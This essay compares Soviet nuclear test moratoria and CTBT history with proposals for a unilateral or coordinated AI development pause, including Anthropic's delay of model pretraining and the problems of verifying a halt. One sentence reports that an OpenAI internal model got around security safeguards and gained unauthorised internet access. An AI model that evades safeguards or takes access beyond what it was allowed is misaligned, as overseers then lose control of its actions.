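Gorbachev announced that second moratorium on 5 October 1991, for one year. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, kept to it and again asked the United States to reciprocate. This time it did, through a bill to suspend American testing that members of both parties introduced in Congress. President George H. W. Bush signed it, very reluctantly, in October 1992.

As von Hippel explains, the law suspended tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 tests for specific safety and reliability problems, and required testing to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped. The weapons laboratories asked for all 15. Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, was not persuaded they were necessary, and Clinton backed her against the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Von Hippel, who attended the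 decisive meeting, remembers a laboratory director suggesting that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. The White House later protected a budget of at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme.

Clinton also took up the goal of a worldwide ban. After more than two years of negotiation, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

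The second moratorium resembled the first, but its circumstances were much more favourable. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Europe, had dissolved, and both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. Republicans had held the Senate in 1986, but Democrats now controlled both houses of Congress, which allowed Congress to impose a halt on a president who did not want one.

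The 1992 law, like the House amendment of 1986, offered American restraint in exchange for restraint by others. That bargain may be the first moratorium's most important legacy, since the moratorium gave supporters of a ban in Congress a reason to write such a bill and build a majority for it. Its connection to the 1992 law is plausible but unproven. Von Hippel attributes the law to the second moratorium, and Bidgood and Revill contrast that success with Gorbachev's earlier attempt.

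### The cuts in tactical weapons

Gorbachev's second moratorium was part of his answer to a much larger American initiative. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but would make the American cuts whether or not it agreed. Eight days later Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, remove tactical weapons from ships, and take 503 long-range missiles off alert.

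Both leaders had strong reasons of their own to act. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and he also wanted to save money. Some Soviet officials doubted his offer was genuine, but the Soviet economy was in crisis, and a government analyst estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that Bush's personal approach may have helped. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev, and Bush telephoned him, before the televised announcement. But both came that same day, so Gorbachev had slightly less notice than Reagan had received in 1985. A telephone call may well have been more persuasive than a letter, but Bush and Gorbachev already knew and largely trusted each other, which probably mattered more.

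The speed had drawbacks, because the two governments never wrote the cuts in tactical weapons into a treaty and Moscow did not adopt everything Bush had proposed.

### When a rival reciprocates

Bidgood and Revill compare these two cases with a third, President Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. They conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their forces, when the step requires a sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and when it builds on recent agreements. They add that some trust must already exist. They also advise governments to discuss a step privately before announcing it, define its limits clearly, and show that they are keeping to it even if the rival does not respond.

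The 1985 moratorium met few of these conditions. The United States was in the middle of modernising its nuclear forces, the Soviet Union could resume testing whenever it liked, and Reagan's officials hardly knew Gorbachev.

The conditions are reasonable, but three cases cannot establish them, as Bidgood and Revill acknowledge. All three involved the same two countries. In 1991 nearly all the conditions were favourable, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Two of the conditions also conflict. A step is most convincing when it requires a real sacrifice, but governments find restraint easiest when they no longer have much use for the weapon. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons had little military value, and Bush's navy already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships.

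The biological case also shows that an apparent success can mislead. Nixon's decision helped produce a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed this.

### The test ban at the end of 2026

The CTBT has still not entered into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 countries have signed it, but it lacks nine of the ratifications it requires. The nine missing countries include the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network is already working, but short-notice inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

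That gap matters most for very small explosions. The United States has accused both China and Russia of conducting them, including an alleged Chinese test in June 2020. Seismic data on that event are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defended the claim that rivals are testing in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (2025).

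In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. The following month President Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to prepare proposals for possible tests. Neither country had openly resumed nuclear explosions by October 2026. The only countries known to have carried them out since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature are India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, six times between 2006 and 2017. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but that he believed it was still exploring its options.

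## How the case bears on a unilateral AI pause

Writers on AI seldom seem to cite Gorbachev's moratorium, although many draw on nuclear history. Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, discussed test moratoria generally in a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He suggested that states could use moratoria to set rules for military AI, such as human control over nuclear weapons, while they cannot agree on treaties. Such rules would govern how militaries use AI rather than slow its development. In 2023 an opponent of long AI pauses cited the 1958 test halt as a temporary moratorium that later became a lasting ban, but omitted that testing resumed in 1961. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had compared a slowdown with Cold War treaties that capped missiles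 but left each country its deterrent.

Those treaties bound both sides. Gorbachev's test moratorium is a closer match for a unilateral AI pause because the United States refused to join it, but the moratorium and an AI pause differ in ways that affect almost every lesson one might draw.

### Three views of a pause

Opponents of a unilateral pause think it would give the lead to developers who take fewer precautions. In 2023, after an open letter called for a temporary pause, critics predicted that a halt in some countries would push research into others with looser rules. They expected the least cautious researchers to move first, and thought progress abroad would soon force the pausing countries to start again. Some critics also argued that a developer with a large lead could use it to slow down when its systems became really dangerous, but that pausing too early might leave it with no lead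 by then.

People still make this argument. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who made it when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took the same side.

PauseAI, a campaign group, has nevertheless urged individual countries to stop without waiting for others. Its supporters argue partly that developers have a duty not to build something dangerous merely because someone else will. They also expect that if the leader stopped, its rivals would slow down because they would have less frontier research to imitate.

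*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, bases its case on self-interest. Most weapons mainly threaten the enemy, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm its maker as much as anyone. Racing is therefore worthwhile only while the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected harm from losing control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning safely is worth 1 and losing control is worth −3. A country with a 50 per cent chance of winning safely and a 20 per cent chance of losing control can expect 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 from racing, so it would do better not to race if staying out were worth zero.

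But staying out is worth zero only if the rival stops too. If the rival carries on and loses control, the country that paused also suffers. The argument therefore supports a joint halt better than a unilateral one, and the Leuven group does not claim that one side should stop regardless of what the other does. It also concedes that problems of trust and verification might prevent a joint halt even when both sides would benefit.

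*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI progress rather than halting it. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

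OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, also favour joint restraint. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A text from Fudan University describes another proposal, for laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification. The reasoning is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

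### Anthropic's delay

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first major stage of building it, from November to at least January 2027. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment (getting a model to act in line with human intentions). Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones.

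This is a small unilateral step. The delay may last only six weeks, and Anthropic's existing models remain available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay is closer to the limited opening moves Osgood recommended in GRIT than to Gorbachev's complete halt.

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wrote that Anthropic wanted other companies to delay too, and asked whether any would. In early December it was too soon to tell. Altman and Brockman's proposal came within hours, but Lotz reported no new delay by OpenAI. OpenAI had already held back training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, so that was not a response to Anthropic's delay.

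Anthropic did get a matching promise for an easier step. When Amodei committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and convenience, but one that delays training loses time against its competitors, so rivals may well agree to evaluators and still refuse a delay.

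Amodei's proposals also met suspicions much like those that greeted Gorbachev's. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying he would otherwise regard the proposals as a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objected to letting the industry police itself.

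China's commerce ministry rejected the September plan (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the essay proposing it, Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Reagan's officials could only suspect that Gorbachev was aiming at SDI, but Amodei stated his aim openly. Export controls may be justified, but they make it harder to present a slowdown to China as mutual restraint.

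### What a pause would cost

The Soviet Union stopped testing but kept a large arsenal of tested weapons that its officials expected to stay effective for years. An AI developer that pauses also keeps its existing models, but much of a frontier model's value comes from being better than competing models, and leads are short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

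If the leading developer is L months ahead and pauses for P months while its rival works at r times its usual speed, the remaining lead is L − rP months. With a six-month lead and a three-month pause, three months remain if the rival keeps its usual speed (r = 1). If the rival had relied on copying the leader and slows to half speed (r = 0.5), 4.5 months remain. The lead disappears when P reaches L/r, which is after six months in the first case and twelve in the second.

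Amodei's own limit corresponds to the first case. He wrote in September that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead. A model by the economist Li Gan gives a figure equivalent to the second. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, so r averages 0.5. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this contribution disappears as the gap closes. The follower therefore gains fastest at the beginning, and a three-month pause would leave a lead of somewhat less than the 4.5 months that the average implies. Gan took his inputs from a scenario rather than measuring them, so the twelve months is an example, not a forecast.

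The Soviet case is no guide to the value of r for AI. American weapon designers did not need Soviet explosions to make progress, so a Soviet halt gave them no technical reason to slow down. If AI developers do depend on copying the leader, a unilateral AI pause could restrain even rivals that do not want to cooperate, which the moratorium could not do.

A pause might also protect the developer from its own technology. The Leuven group contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists understood their weapon well and knew it mainly endangered the target. Gorbachev's halt likewise did little to protect the Soviet Union from its own warheads. But in Gan's model, some rules that slow the leader can lower the risk from its own programme while raising the risk to the world. This happens when the follower keeps racing and catches up late in the race, when both have very capable systems.

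Whether the pausing party is ahead also matters. Soviet officials judged the two arsenals about equal, so Gorbachev had no clear lead to lose. A leading AI developer has some margin to use up, and its pause would deprive rivals of a source of ideas. A developer already behind has no such margin, and its pause would not slow the frontier. Even a leader's margin may be small. Gan's follower, still starting six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve if it has as much computing power as the leader.

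*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has more room to pause than these figures suggest. In Parrack's view, its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more research, that computing power would let the United States run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could make up lost time. If this is right, computing power would give the United States some of the security during a pause that the existing arsenal gave the Soviet Union. Parrack also discusses ways the advantage could fail, for example if China pools its computing power when the United States cannot, or if export controls collapse.

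In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a small lead in AI models would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, the United States would lose less by pausing.

### Whether rivals can see the halt

The United States could tell from distant seismometers that the Soviet Union had broadly stopped testing. Cleobury points out that a nuclear test in breach of a moratorium would be obvious, but secret preparations for one would not be.

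Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. The same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run safety research, so an outsider who sees a busy data centre does not know which it is doing. What counts as stopping is also less clear. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, but developers can also improve models with better data and algorithms, so Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a cap on training compute.

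Checking a halt therefore requires access to the developer itself. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators would be far more intrusive than seismometers 200 kilometres from a test site. The Soviet government made even those seismic stations in Kazakhstan shut down around its tests, and Washington and Beijing would probably be no more willing to accept foreign inspectors in their best laboratories.

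Even good inspection may become less useful as a pause goes on. Gan imagines two countries that agree to freeze their most advanced AI but keep adding chips, and assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would have much more computing power and would need only 5.74 months, although the gap in capability would be the same. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, so both would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

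In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months, which is coincidentally about as long as the Soviet halt lasted. The date depends heavily on his assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries also carry out verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last 25.5 months. These dates are less secure than the general point that a pause that lets computing power grow needs stronger verification over time, or limits on the chips themselves.

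Nuclear testing had a weaker version of this problem. A side that prepared during a halt could resume with a burst of tests, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, but a few months of secret preparation could not overturn the balance between two large arsenals.

### Stopping and starting again

The Soviet Union had kept its laboratories and test sites, and it tested again eleven weeks after senior officials sent the leadership their plan for ending the moratorium. An AI company that paused but kept its staff and chips could probably restart at least as easily. It would also have more computing power than when it stopped, so it would recover some of the lost time.

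Critics in 2023 saw this as a danger. They calculated that if chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause. Developers might then make a sudden leap that safety researchers could not keep up with. This is a serious objection to a long pause that does not restrict chips, but it has little force against a six-week delay.

A party that can easily resume loses less by pausing, but its rivals have less reason to rely on the pause. For a formal agreement, Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before withdrawing, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. Gorbachev offered no notice period. Anthropic has given an earliest date for resuming that does not depend on what its rivals do, so it can resume without having to declare that its offer has failed.

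Some critics worried that a temporary AI pause would become permanent because nobody could prove a new system safe. The Soviet moratorium suggests that this is less likely when one side stops alone. American testing gave Soviet defence officials an increasingly strong argument for ending the moratorium, and a rival's progress would put similar pressure on a country or company that paused AI development by itself.

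### Governments and companies

Gorbachev could stop every nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union, but Amodei can stop only Anthropic's training, and other American companies can carry on. Anthropic's own decision therefore depends on its lead over its nearest competitor of any nationality, not on the American lead over China. It also has new investors to satisfy. The company raised $81 billion in a record share offering on 19 November, less than two weeks before it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

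Amodei hopes to influence competitors by example. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A delay avoids some of this problem because the example it sets is one of slowing down.

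Anthropic can also ask the American government to require the company's domestic competitors to accept the same limits. Gorbachev had no such option, because no authority stood above the two superpowers. In November Amodei called for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He also thinks some agreements between companies would raise legal problems, so even voluntary coordination may need government help. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety.

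The closest parallel in the history of testing is the pressure Congress put on Reagan in 1986 and Bush in 1992 to limit nuclear tests. A company that pauses could likewise give legislators a reason to restrain its competitors, even if none of them follows voluntarily. A US law would not bind developers in China, so a national slowdown would still need either a lead over China longer than the delay or an agreement that both governments could verify.
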